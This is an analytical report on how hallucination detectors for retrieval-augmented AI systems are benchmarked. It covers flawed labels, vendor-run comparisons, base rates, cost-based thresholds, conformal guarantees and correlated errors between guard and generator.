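Newer models still hallucinate. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites rates of 6.5 to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on Vectara's leaderboard of summaries in October 2026. Vectara has measured these rates with its own guard, HHEM, since it started the leaderboard in 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues). So a high rate can mean that a model hallucinates often or that HHEM misjudges the model's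 style.

FaithBench, the set of difficult cases on which no detector scored above 58% in 2024, uses output from more recent models than RAGTruth does. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge in response to the limits of existing detectors. It is an LLM judge that is given examples of hallucinations people have already marked. This suits a leaderboard, which can reuse the same documents for every new model, but a guard in a live system has to check answers to questions that nobody has labelled yet.

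### Errors written on purpose

Annotators have to read many good answers to find natural hallucinations, so some developers have a language model write wrong answers instead. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes the test much easier. The Amazon researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect hallucinations and tested it on three sets of questions with source texts. In HaluEval, GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers on request. The other two sets, RAGTruth's questions and the researchers' new TRIVIA+, contain natural hallucinations.

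| Test set | Hallucinations | F1 | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on purpose | 0.996 | 99% | 100% |
| RAGTruth questions | Natural | 0.671 | 70% | 64% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 77% | 58% |

Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinations, a larger share than in the other two sets, and this difference explains part of the gap in F1. But the catch rate also fell, and it does not depend on that share.

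The likely reason is that answers written to be wrong share other traits too. When Chen and colleagues used a classifier to plot answers by similarity, HaluEval's hallucinations stood apart from its good answers, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with the good ones. A guard trained on HaluEval can learn to recognise deliberately wrong answers without learning to check a source. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because a model told to write a wrong answer may write a correct one.

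TRIVIA+ also has much longer source texts than RAGTruth, up to 94,000 characters. All the detectors did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The F1 of a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.72 on medium-length sources to 0.62 on long ones, and the trained model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Some of the drop could be due to a different share of hallucinations among the long examples, and newer judges may do better. But many company manuals and contracts are longer than 800 words, and a guard's score on short web passages says little about how well it will check them.

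Planted errors are more useful for checking whether a guard responds to them in proportion. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test with five versions of an answer, from the original to one with many added errors. A good judge should give each version a lower score than the one before. The test measures this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is −1 here when the order is perfect. A judge based on a small Gemma 3 model scored −0.79, while a larger Gemma 3 model combined with natural language inference scored −0.96. The difference may come from the method, the larger model or both. A guard could also rank all five versions correctly and still pass the version with a single wrong date.

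### Eleven test sets in one score

LLM-AggreFact is the most widely used comparison of groundedness guards. It combines RAGTruth with ten other sets of human-labelled claims, including summaries of news and meetings, Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite, and answers to experts' questions. The guard receives a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. Its score is its average balanced accuracy across the eleven sets.

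The table below shows selected results. The first two rows are from November 2026, as reported by Hobbs and Hinson, and the rest are from a comparison that Bergeron and colleagues made in 2025 for their own HalluGuard.

| Guard | Parameters | Average | RAGTruth | Experts' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% | 87.8% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
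| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 77.6% | 85.9% | 60.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | 84.0% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not public | 77.2% | 86.1% | 60.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% | 82.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 75.9% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 74.4% | 82.9% | 58.5% |

A guard's size makes little difference to its score unless the model is very small. HalluGuard has about a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and scores slightly higher, which helps companies that want to run a guard on their own machines. But a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

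The average gives every set equal weight, so RAGTruth, which supplies 16,371 of the test's 29,320 claims, counts no more than the 358 claims from Wikipedia. The score on the set most like a company's own use is therefore more useful to it than the average. For a RAG system, that set is probably RAGTruth. HalluGuard's 84% on RAGTruth corresponds to a catch rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

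All the guards score only around 60% on experts' questions, where guessing would give 50%. Because the guards are so different, their similar scores suggest a problem with the material. Deciding whether a document supports a specialist's claim may require knowledge that all the guards lack, or many of the labels may be wrong. Either way, a law firm or hospital can't assume that a guard's average score will apply to its own documents.

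### Progress by 2026

The best score rose by only about two points between the two comparisons. The top five systems on the public leaderboard in November 2026 were all "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. They did no better than the older models on experts' questions.

GauntletScore puts questions about each claim to two decision models, called readers, and usually also to a general language model. It counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who work at its developer, Genstrata, report an average score of 79.51%, compared with 79.45% for the best system on the leaderboard. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so the 0.06-point lead doesn't show that GauntletScore is better. With an interval that wide, many of the small differences in the table above may not be real either.

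Their test method deserves more attention than the lead. They chose the rules and thresholds on a separate development set, fixed the system before running it on any test claim, committed in advance to when they would stop, and ran every test claim exactly once. They also published the verdict on each claim. A developer who adjusts a guard after seeing its test results will get a score that is partly luck.

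GauntletScore scored only slightly higher than its own best components. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the whole system scored 80.0% and its general language model alone scored 79.6%, which is not a significant difference. On the full test, the system scored 1.7 points higher than the better of its two decision models, but only 0.9 points higher when one set of 558 news summaries was excluded. The extra models do provide a record of the evidence behind each verdict, which an employee can inspect.

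Hobbs and Hinson's results also show that guards with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. All three models had similar balanced accuracy. The two decision models passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while the general language model caught more unsupported claims but also flagged more supported ones. An airline that answers refund questions might prefer the general language model, while a team of analysts who have to review every flag might prefer the decision models.

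### Finding every error

A guard can correctly reject an answer even if it has missed most of the errors in it. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about a summary of an article on the Moon landing. The article gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, and says they landed four days after their launch on July 16, 1969. The summary gives both ages as 39 and the landing date as July 16. A guard that notices only the wrong age will correctly reject the summary. But if the company then has an employee or another model fix only what the guard found, the summary will still go out with the wrong date.

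Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore tested whether models could list every error. They wrote a separate description of each error in about 1,100 flawed summaries and added 284 summaries without errors. Four models from 2024 listed the errors they found, and GPT-4o matched these lists to the reference descriptions. The researchers checked the matching against human judgement and found a precision of 95% and a recall of 92%.

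Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.67. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored between 0.56 and 0.59 under the same instructions, which asked the models to reason before answering. The four models averaged 0.60 with these instructions and 0.46 without the reasoning or any examples. Newer models would probably do better, but the kinds of mistake are still worth checking for.

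One common mistake was to flag a summary for leaving something out. The models had instructions to check only what the summary contained, and a summary has to omit most of the article. In a company, this mistake would produce false alarms on short, correct replies.

The models also tended not to flag details that were true but missing from the article. If an article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, a model may not flag the name. To find out why, the researchers replaced such details with false ones, for example by naming a different British city as the site of a protest. The models detected 88% of these. They had apparently been checking the details against what they learned in training, not just against the article.

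For an airline, a judge could therefore pass a sentence such as "You can cancel free of charge within 24 hours" because many airlines allow it, even if this airline's policy doesn't mention it. A test set that labels true claims from outside the source as acceptable would not reveal the problem.

The study also found that an LLM judge missed more errors when the researchers first asked whether a summary contained any, and asked for a list only if it said yes, than when they asked for the list straight away. Even for a yes-or-no verdict, it worked better to ask for a list of errors and reject the summary if the list wasn't empty.

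### When the labels are wrong

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their test from an older set of labelled summaries. They had a language model suggest errors that the earlier annotators might have missed, then reviewed its suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries labelled as clean in the older set, 128 contained errors. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

RAGTruth has a similar problem. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, a relabelled version of 408 of its answers, in which the number of marked phrases rose from 86 to 865. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole increase, and the new annotators may also have applied a stricter definition or divided long passages into more pieces. Yu and colleagues also relabelled the whole evaluation part of RAGTruth, 2,675 answers, and found about 1.7 times as many hallucinations as the original labels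 showed.

Missing labels can distort a guard's score in both directions. If the guard finds a real error that nobody marked, the test counts a false alarm, which makes the guard look worse. If the guard and the annotators overlook the same error, the test counts a correct pass, which makes it look better. On RAGTruth++, the second effect is easy to see:

| Guard | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
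| RT4CHART | 72% | 85% |
| HHEM | 27% | 100% |
| LettuceDetect, a token-level detector | 23% | 92% |
| MetaQA | 22% | 94% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 14% | 84% |

The four older guards were nearly always right when they flagged an answer, but they missed most of the hallucinations. Yu and colleagues developed RT4CHART themselves and had to adapt three of the others (HHEM, MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT) to a test in which the source text is the only evidence. The results also depend on who did the relabelling. On Yu and colleagues' own larger set, HHEM caught 61% and RT4CHART 92%. Two of the researchers made the final decisions on the labels for that set, and reviewed only the 58% of answers where a language model disagreed with the old label.

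Wrong labels can also make guards seem less accurate than they are. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older sets of news summaries, then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other. Correcting the labels raised Gemini's accuracy on the first set from 88% to 96%.

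That improvement is probably overstated. The two reviewers, who co-wrote the paper, saw the models' explanations before deciding, and a well-argued explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the case was decided by a vote of five, in which each of the two models had one vote. The researchers also didn't review cases where both models agreed with the label, so they could not find errors shared by all three. A fairer review would include some of those cases and hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers.

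### Labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so some developers use labels from an LLM judge instead. To measure how this affects scores, Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ with a judge that agreed with the human labels 75% of the time. They then tested a version of the same judge with three examples added to its instructions. Its F1 was 0.69 against the human labels but 0.93 against the judge's labels. The higher score mostly reflects the judge's agreement with itself. For a detector trained on human labels, switching to the judge's labels raised F1 much less, from 0.66 to 0.71.

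An even cheaper method is to compare the generator's answer with a reference answer and label it a hallucination if the two share few words. Like a guard that checks prose by matching words, this method can miss an error that changes only one word, such as "You must apply after you travel" instead of "You must apply before you travel".

The way Chen and colleagues selected questions for TRIVIA+ gives a rough idea of how poor such labels would be. To find more hallucinations, they kept only questions on which the largest of their three generators gave an answer that barely overlapped with the reference. Human annotators found hallucinations in just 35% of the answers. This is not an exact error rate for the method, because it covers answers from all three generators and the researchers filtered by only one. But the share should have been far higher if low overlap reliably indicated a hallucination.

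Even trained human annotators make mistakes. After two rounds of training, each TRIVIA+ annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence. If a test has only one label per answer, its labels could easily be wrong more often than the guards it compares.

### When vendors compare guards

Most of the comparisons of commercial guards that a buyer will find are by companies that sell a guard. Sardana, for instance, compared a plain LLM judge, HHEM, Lynx, a grading model called Prometheus 2, and Cleanlab's TLM on six RAG datasets. TLM ranked first or second on all six. The paper lists San Jose State University as Sardana's affiliation, but the code is in Cleanlab's repository. Cleanlab also published a version on its website that Sardana wrote with Jonas Mueller, one of the two Cleanlab researchers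 who developed the 2023 method that combines agreement and self-assessment.

The comparison between TLM and the plain judge is the most informative because both used GPT-4o mini. They did about equally well on the two sets of financial questions, but TLM did better on medical research, simplified explanations, and passages that require counting or arithmetic. This suggests that sampling several answers helps on some tasks but not others.

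HHEM was at a disadvantage because Sardana counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, while HHEM checks only whether the source supports an answer. Sardana included Lynx in only two of the six tests because it had been trained on data from the other four, which come from HaluBench, a collection that Lynx's developers released with the model. Sardana left out the rest of HaluBench after finding many wrong labels. Leaving out bad data is reasonable, but a researcher with ties to a vendor should not be the only one who decides which data is bad.

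No method did very well on the simplified explanations. According to one source, nitrogen-fixing bacteria live on the roots of legumes, but the generator's explanation for a child names corn and wheat instead. Such an error is hard to find among the harmless changes that come with any simplification.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* sorts nearly 700 examples by type of error, such as a wrong name or a wrong circumstance. The company ranks two of its own products first, one of them a version of MiniCheck, and says that Google's and Microsoft's guards are less accurate. But in another vendor's comparison, MiniCheck was hardly better than guessing.

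### A 94% score on drug questions

That vendor is Blue Guardrails, and its test set is PlaceboBench. According to the company's *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, PlaceboBench contains 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres, along with official documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven language models each answered every question, producing 483 answers, and people marked the unsupported phrases. The test is closer to a real deployment than most because it uses real questions, long documents and recent models.

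The company tested its own guard and six others. Besides the results it reports, the table shows two rules that need no guard at all:

| Guard or rule | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Flag every answer | About 45% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 53.6% |
| Pass every answer | About 55% |
| RAGAS, an LLM judge using GPT-5.2 | 62.0% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |

The other three, MiniCheck and the guards from Google and Microsoft, scored between HHEM and AWS. Blue Guardrails calls these results marginally better than guessing and compares them with the 45% that a guard would score by flagging everything. A guard that passed everything would score higher than that, and slightly higher than HHEM did.

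But the way Blue Guardrails set the thresholds could explain some of the poor results. For HHEM, RAGAS and AWS, it chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the test answers. This gives each guard its best possible F1, but it can lower accuracy because F1 doesn't count the good answers a guard correctly passes. A guard that flagged every answer in PlaceboBench would score an F1 of about 0.62.

This effect was large in Chen and colleagues' test of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with several newly sampled ones. They also chose a threshold to maximise F1. On RAGTruth's questions, one version caught 94% of hallucinations but also flagged most of the good answers, so only 36% of its verdicts were right. Their figures imply that passing every answer would have been right about 82% of the time.

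The thresholds can't fully explain the poor results, because the other three guards did badly without this tuning. Long documents are a more plausible reason. Microsoft's guard could not process source texts longer than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 of the answers. Scores on TRIVIA+ also fell for long sources. A pharmaceutical company therefore has good reason to test a guard on its own documents before relying on it.

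The 94.4% is harder to accept because it is higher than the rates at which people agreed with each other in other tests. Two trained annotators agreed on 91.8% of RAGTruth's answers, and Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 83 to 88% of the disputed summaries. The gap between guards is even wider for individual claims, on which Blue Guardrails reports an F1 of 92% for its own guard and 22 to 24% for the three others that mark phrases. PlaceboBench may have unusually clear labels. But Blue Guardrails created both the test and the guard, so the two could share detailed rules about what counts as a hallucination, and the other guards would not have had those rules.

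An independent replication would use new questions and answers that Blue Guardrails has never seen. People with no connection to any vendor would label the answers using written rules, without seeing any guard's verdict. Every guard that accepts instructions would get the same rules. The researchers would set all thresholds using answers kept out of the test, and either give every guard the same documents or count a document that a guard can't process as a failure. They would report catch rates and false alarm rates, so a hospital could see how many dangerous errors remain and a support team how many good answers it would lose.

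They would also need more questions. The test has 483 answers but only 69 questions, with seven answers to each. Answers to the same question rely on the same documents and often involve the same difficulty, so they provide less evidence than answers to 483 different questions would. The gap between 62% and 94% is much too large to be due to chance, but the order of the six other guards could easily change with another 69 questions.

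## How many errors does a guard remove, and how many good answers does it block?

Tests measure a guard's catch rate and false alarm rate. A company also needs to know its own system's base rate of errors to work out how many the guard would leave.

Call the catch rate t, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b. Every claim then falls into one of four groups. The last column gives the counts that Bergeron and colleagues report for their guard HalluGuard on RAGTruth:

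| Claims | Share of all claims | HalluGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | tb | 984 |
| Hallucinations passed | (1 − t)b | 282 |
| Good claims flagged | f(1 − b) | 1,396 |
| Good claims passed | (1 − f)(1 − b) | 13,649 |

Precision compares the two flagged groups, and the escape rate compares the two passed groups:

precision = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

escape rate = (1 − t)b / ((1 − t)b + (1 − f)(1 − b))

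By HalluGuard's counts, 7.8% of claims were wrong. The guard caught 77.7% of these and also flagged 9.3% of the correct claims. Of the 2,380 claims it flagged, 984 (41%) were wrong. A company that withheld every flagged claim would lose 15% of all claims, and the error rate among the rest would fall from 7.8% to 2.0%.

Bergeron and colleagues report that HalluGuard passes 90.7% of good claims, which they call essential for user trust. The figure is correct, but the guard still flagged 1,396 good claims while catching 984 bad ones. They also warn that too many false alarms may reduce trust.

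The same guard looks very different with another generator. This table keeps HalluGuard's catch rate and false alarm rate and changes only the base rate:

| Base rate | Precision | Claims withheld | Escape rate | Good claims withheld per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 23% | 5.8% | 0.5 |
| 7.8% | 41% | 15% | 2.0% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 8% | 10% | 0.25% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.02% | 119 |

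If a company replaces a generator that gets 7.8% of claims wrong with one that gets 1% wrong, its customers see far fewer errors. But the employee who reviews the flags now finds a real error in only one of every thirteen, down from two in five, and may stop reading them carefully. The number of flags falls by only a third, because most were already false alarms. The share of flags that are correct could fall even further, because the better generator's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

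The number of errors that get past a guard depends on the volume of values and the share that are wrong, as well as on the catch rate. Răduță and colleagues argue that a judge with a 95% catch rate would let thousands of errors a month through an insurer's document pipeline. If 5% of the extracted values are wrong, that judge misses an error in one of every 400 values. Missing 2,000 errors a month would therefore take 800,000 values, which a large insurer might process but a small one wouldn't.

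All these figures are for single claims, but companies often withhold whole answers. If false alarms were independent, HalluGuard would flag at least one claim in 62% of answers with ten good claims (1 − 0.907¹⁰). False alarms probably cluster, though, because a guard that misreads one long table will flag several claims from it and none in other answers. The share of good answers blocked would then be lower than 62%, but still above the 9.3% for a single claim. Counting the good answers blocked in a trial is a more reliable way to measure this share than calculating it from a claim-level score.

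### How often do current models hallucinate?

Developers' figures don't give a company a base rate it can simply copy, because the tests differ so much. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports a rate for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October 2026. Aigazine reports rates for GPT-5.2 from the system card behind OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* of December 2025, and a chart by OpenAI covers the original GPT-5. The table also includes the rates from Vectara's leaderboard of summaries:

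| Model and test | Wrong claims | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's internal test, low reasoning effort | – | 16.7% |
| Newest models from four developers, Vectara's summaries, October 2026 | – | 6.5–19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations | 0.8% | 5.8% (major errors only) |
| GPT-5 Thinking, ChatGPT conversations with web browsing | 4.5% | 4.8% (major errors only) |

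The error rate in the GPT-5.2 row depends heavily on the unit counted. A vendor could truthfully advertise a rate of 0.8%, even though about one in seventeen whole responses contains a major error.

Even for one model and one developer, the rates depend on the test. In the comparison Aigazine reports, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. Compared with OpenAI's earlier chart, the first figure is a quarter as high and the second is 1.5 times as high. The two tests must have used different conversations, or counted claims or major errors differently.

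Access to information also affects how often a model hallucinates. On three public tests of factual accuracy, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 0.7 to 1.0% for GPT-5 Thinking with web browsing. Without browsing, the model's rate was 1.1% on the easiest test and 3.7% on the hardest, where the worst of seven models reached 37.7%.

Vectara's rates, by contrast, are high because its test gives the model a source text and counts anything the text doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it's true. Vectara also describes its newer leaderboard as significantly more challenging than the old one. On PlaceboBench, which uses long documents about medicines, about 45% of answers contained a hallucination. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview separate factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card.

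The 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra needs the most caution. Blake calls it "the floor, not the ceiling" for what companies will encounter. But it probably comes from the only hallucination test that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists for this model, which uses cases flagged by users. In this kind of test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model responds to ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use. For typical questions, then, 16.7% is closer to a ceiling, although a company with unusually difficult questions could see more.

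According to Blake, the rate was previously 53.6%, and this drop may overstate the improvement. The test is made up of conversations in which an older model got something wrong, so a new model that is just as unreliable but makes different mistakes would score better than the old one.

The conditions of a test can also be unclear. OpenAI's announcement describes GPT-6 Astra's scores as "the maximum at any effort" (Fortune, 2026), so a company that runs the model at a lower effort setting to save money may get worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain OpenAI's evaluations, and the article mentions the hallucination test in this context.

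Most model developers report progress on hallucination. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic calls hallucination "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But a new version isn't always better in use. Developers who tried GPT-6.2 in November 2026 complained of more hallucinations despite its strong benchmark scores, according to the Chinese news report *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (极客公园, 2026). Their complaints are impressions rather than measurements, but they are a reason to measure the base rate again after every change of model.

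A company can do this by having people check a random sample of its own answers. Estimating a low error rate precisely takes a large sample. If reviewers find 5 errors in 500 single-claim answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%, which would put HalluGuard's precision between about 3% and 17%.

### What a mistake costs

A guard with low precision can still be useful. Blocking twelve good answers may be worth it to stop one wrong answer that would cost the company a great deal.

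Suppose a guard estimates that an answer has probability p of being wrong. Delivering it has an expected cost of p × c_error, where c_error is the cost of delivering a wrong answer. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_block, where c_block is the cost of withholding a good one. The company should withhold the answer when the first cost is larger, which is when

p > c_block / (c_error + c_block)

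Air Canada had to pay C$812 for its chatbot's mistake. If a mistake by an airline's refund chatbot costs that much and handing a customer to an employee costs C$8, the airline should withhold any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 8 / (812 + 8), or about 1%. That includes an answer that is 98% likely to be right.

Suppose the airline's own staff use a search tool. If the tool withholds a good answer, an employee spends ten minutes, worth C$5, finding it by hand. A wrong answer wastes C$10 of work before the employee notices and looks up the right one anyway. The threshold is 5 / (10 + 5), or 33%, so the tool should show many answers that the chatbot should block.

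The formula includes no cost for withholding a wrong answer. If an employee has to handle every withheld answer, right or wrong, the threshold becomes c_block / c_error. That hardly changes the result for the chatbot, where an error costs a hundred times as much as a handover.

HalluGuard returns only a label, so there is no score to compare with the threshold. But the chance that a flagged claim is wrong is the guard's precision, and the chance that a passed claim is wrong is its escape rate. With one claim per answer, the rule gives these decisions:

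| | Chance of error | Refund chatbot (threshold 1%) | Search tool (threshold 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 7.8%, flagged | 41% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Base rate 7.8%, passed | 2.0% | Withhold | Deliver |
| Base rate 1%, flagged | 8% | Withhold | Deliver |
| Base rate 1%, passed | 0.25% | Deliver | Deliver |

With the weaker generator, the airline should not run the refund chatbot, because even the answers that pass the guard are too risky. HalluGuard could make the chatbot safe enough only if the generator's own error rate were below about 4%. With the better generator, the guard is useful for the chatbot but not for the search tool, which should deliver every answer. A guard that only gives a label is useful when the company's threshold lies between the escape rate and the precision.

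The result depends heavily on the costs, and companies rarely know them well. Most customers who are told the wrong refund rule never go to a tribunal. If only one wrong answer in ten led to a payment of C$812, and the others cost nothing, the threshold would be 9%, and the airline could run the chatbot even with the weaker generator. But C$812 leaves out the lawyers' time and the bad publicity.

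A company can set any threshold on a guard that gives each claim a score, but the score has to be a real probability, and that probability also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose a score means a 50% chance of error when the generator gets 7.8% of claims wrong. If a new generator gets only 1% wrong, and the guard scores good and bad claims as it did before, the same score means a chance of about 11%. The search tool should withhold a claim with that score if it came from the old generator, but deliver it if it came from the new one. A company that makes this switch and keeps the old threshold will block more claims than it meant to.

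### Withholding half the answers

Răduță and colleagues tested abstention with the simplified version of HALO that matches an answer's figures and wording against the source. They ranked 2,700 RAGTruth answers by how well the source supported them, then dropped the least supported ones. Accuracy here means the share of remaining answers without a hallucination:

| Answers dropped | Accuracy of the rest |
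|---|---|
| None | 65.1% |
| 20% | 67.4% |
| 50% | 76.0% |

They interpret this as the tradeoff they intended, in which the system answers fewer questions but does so more reliably. They argue that in a regulated industry, declining to answer is nearly always less harmful than making a confident mistake.

Dropping the lower-ranked half of the answers is a poor trade, however. Based on the percentages, that half contained about 620 hallucinated answers and 730 good ones. The company would lose 42% of its good answers, and nearly a quarter of the answers it still delivered would contain a hallucination. The ranking also did little to separate the worst answers from the doubtful ones. About 44% of answers in the lowest-ranked fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 47% of answers in the 30% ranked just above them.

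Withholding every answer about structured records, without checking any of them, would have done better. These were a third of all answers, and about 64% of them contained a hallucination. The rest would have been about 80% accurate, with a third of the total withheld instead of half. Some of HALO's improvement may also come from withholding this type of answer, since the matching method flags structured-record answers far more often than summaries.

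These results are for a weak signal, and Răduță and colleagues say the commercial product adds an LLM judge. When they ran two judges on the same answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each had an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.64 for matching. They did not repeat the abstention test with the judges, but judges that rank answers this well should block far fewer good answers for the same accuracy.

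### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold based on costs needs reliable probabilities, which many guards don't provide. Conformal methods limit how often errors get through, using only a set of labelled examples and a score that tends to be higher for hallucinations.

Suppose the airline wants to catch at least 90% of its chatbot's hallucinations. It collects the guard's risk scores for 99 past hallucinations, sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest, and withholds every answer that scores at least that high. The next hallucination's score can fall in 100 positions relative to those 99, from below the lowest to above the highest. If the new hallucination comes from the same mix as the others, every position is equally likely. Ten of the positions are below the threshold, so the guard has a 10% chance of missing the hallucination.

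To miss at most a share α of hallucinations, a company with n example hallucinations sets the guard's threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If k is 0, there are too few examples and the guard has to withhold everything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 examples, which become harder to collect as the generator improves. If 1% of its answers are hallucinations, people would have to check about 9,900 random answers to find 99.

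The guarantee holds for any guard, however poor. If the scores were random, the threshold would still catch 90% of hallucinations by withholding about 90% of all answers. The guarantee limits only the missed errors, so how many good answers the guard blocks depends on its quality.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples the airline might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between 5% and 16%, and collecting more examples narrows this range.

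The escape rate still rises and falls with the base rate even when a company limits missed errors. A related method instead aims to limit the share of delivered answers that contain a false claim. The company labels a random set of answers claim by claim and finds the lowest-scoring false claim in each. It then sets the threshold so that at most 10% of these answers have a false claim below it, with the same small correction for the size of the set. The guard deletes every claim at or above the threshold, so at least 90% of delivered answers should contain no false claim. However, the method can meet this target by delivering very short answers, as can a corrector that works by deleting.

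Both guarantees depend on future answers coming from the same mix as the labelled ones. Suppose the airline chose its threshold when customers asked only about refunds, and later lets the chatbot answer baggage questions too. The baggage rules are in long tables, where the guard catches only 60% of hallucinations. Once half of the hallucinations are about baggage, the overall catch rate falls to 75%, even though nobody has changed the guard or the threshold.

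Even when nothing changes, the average can also hide poor performance on one topic. A guard that catches 95% of hallucinations about refunds and 70% of those about baggage catches 90% overall if four-fifths of them are about refunds. An airline that cares about both topics needs a separate threshold and set of examples for each. If the people who labelled the examples overlooked some errors, as RAGTruth's annotators did, the guarantee covers only the kinds of error they noticed.

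The guarantee also stops holding when a company changes generators, because the new model's mistakes may look different even if customers ask the same questions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later. A company that adopted both would have needed a new set of labelled hallucinations for each.

Monitoring can show when it is time to collect new examples. HALO's design includes a layer that scores every run and raises an alert when the results drift from their usual level. But an alert based on the guard's own scores may not go off in the baggage example, because the guard scores the hallucinations it misses as good answers. The airline would find out sooner by having someone check a few random answers every week, including answers that passed the guard.

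## When do the guard and the generator make the same mistake?

A company whose guard misses too many hallucinations can add a second one. If each guard misses 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, the second should catch 80% of what the first missed, so 4% get past both. A third such guard would bring that down to 0.8%. Răduță and colleagues use this reasoning for HALO when they describe the share of errors that escape as the "product of independent layers' misses".

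Multiplying the guards' miss rates works only if an error that gets past the first guard is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Răduță and colleagues argue that this may not hold because an LLM judge is a language model like the generator, so a plausible false statement from the generator may also get past the judge. If the search step returns a confidently worded but wrong passage, the generator may repeat the error and the judge may miss it. The researchers expect checks that use no language model, such as matching figures against the source, to prevent these shared errors, but accept that the problem remains wherever such checks don't apply.

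### What correlation costs

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the checkers' mistakes. The first part is the simple product, and the second is what the correlation adds. For two guards that each miss 20%, the square roots multiply to 0.16, which gives these results:

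| Correlation (r) | Missed by both | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.3, more than twice as many hallucinations get past both guards as a company would expect from multiplying.

A more accurate second guard can help more than a more independent one. Suppose the joint miss rate is 8.8%, as in the table, and the company has two candidates to replace the second guard. One still misses 20% but lowers the correlation to 0.2, which cuts the joint miss rate to 7.2%. The other leaves the correlation at 0.3 but misses only 10%, which cuts the joint miss rate to 5.6%.

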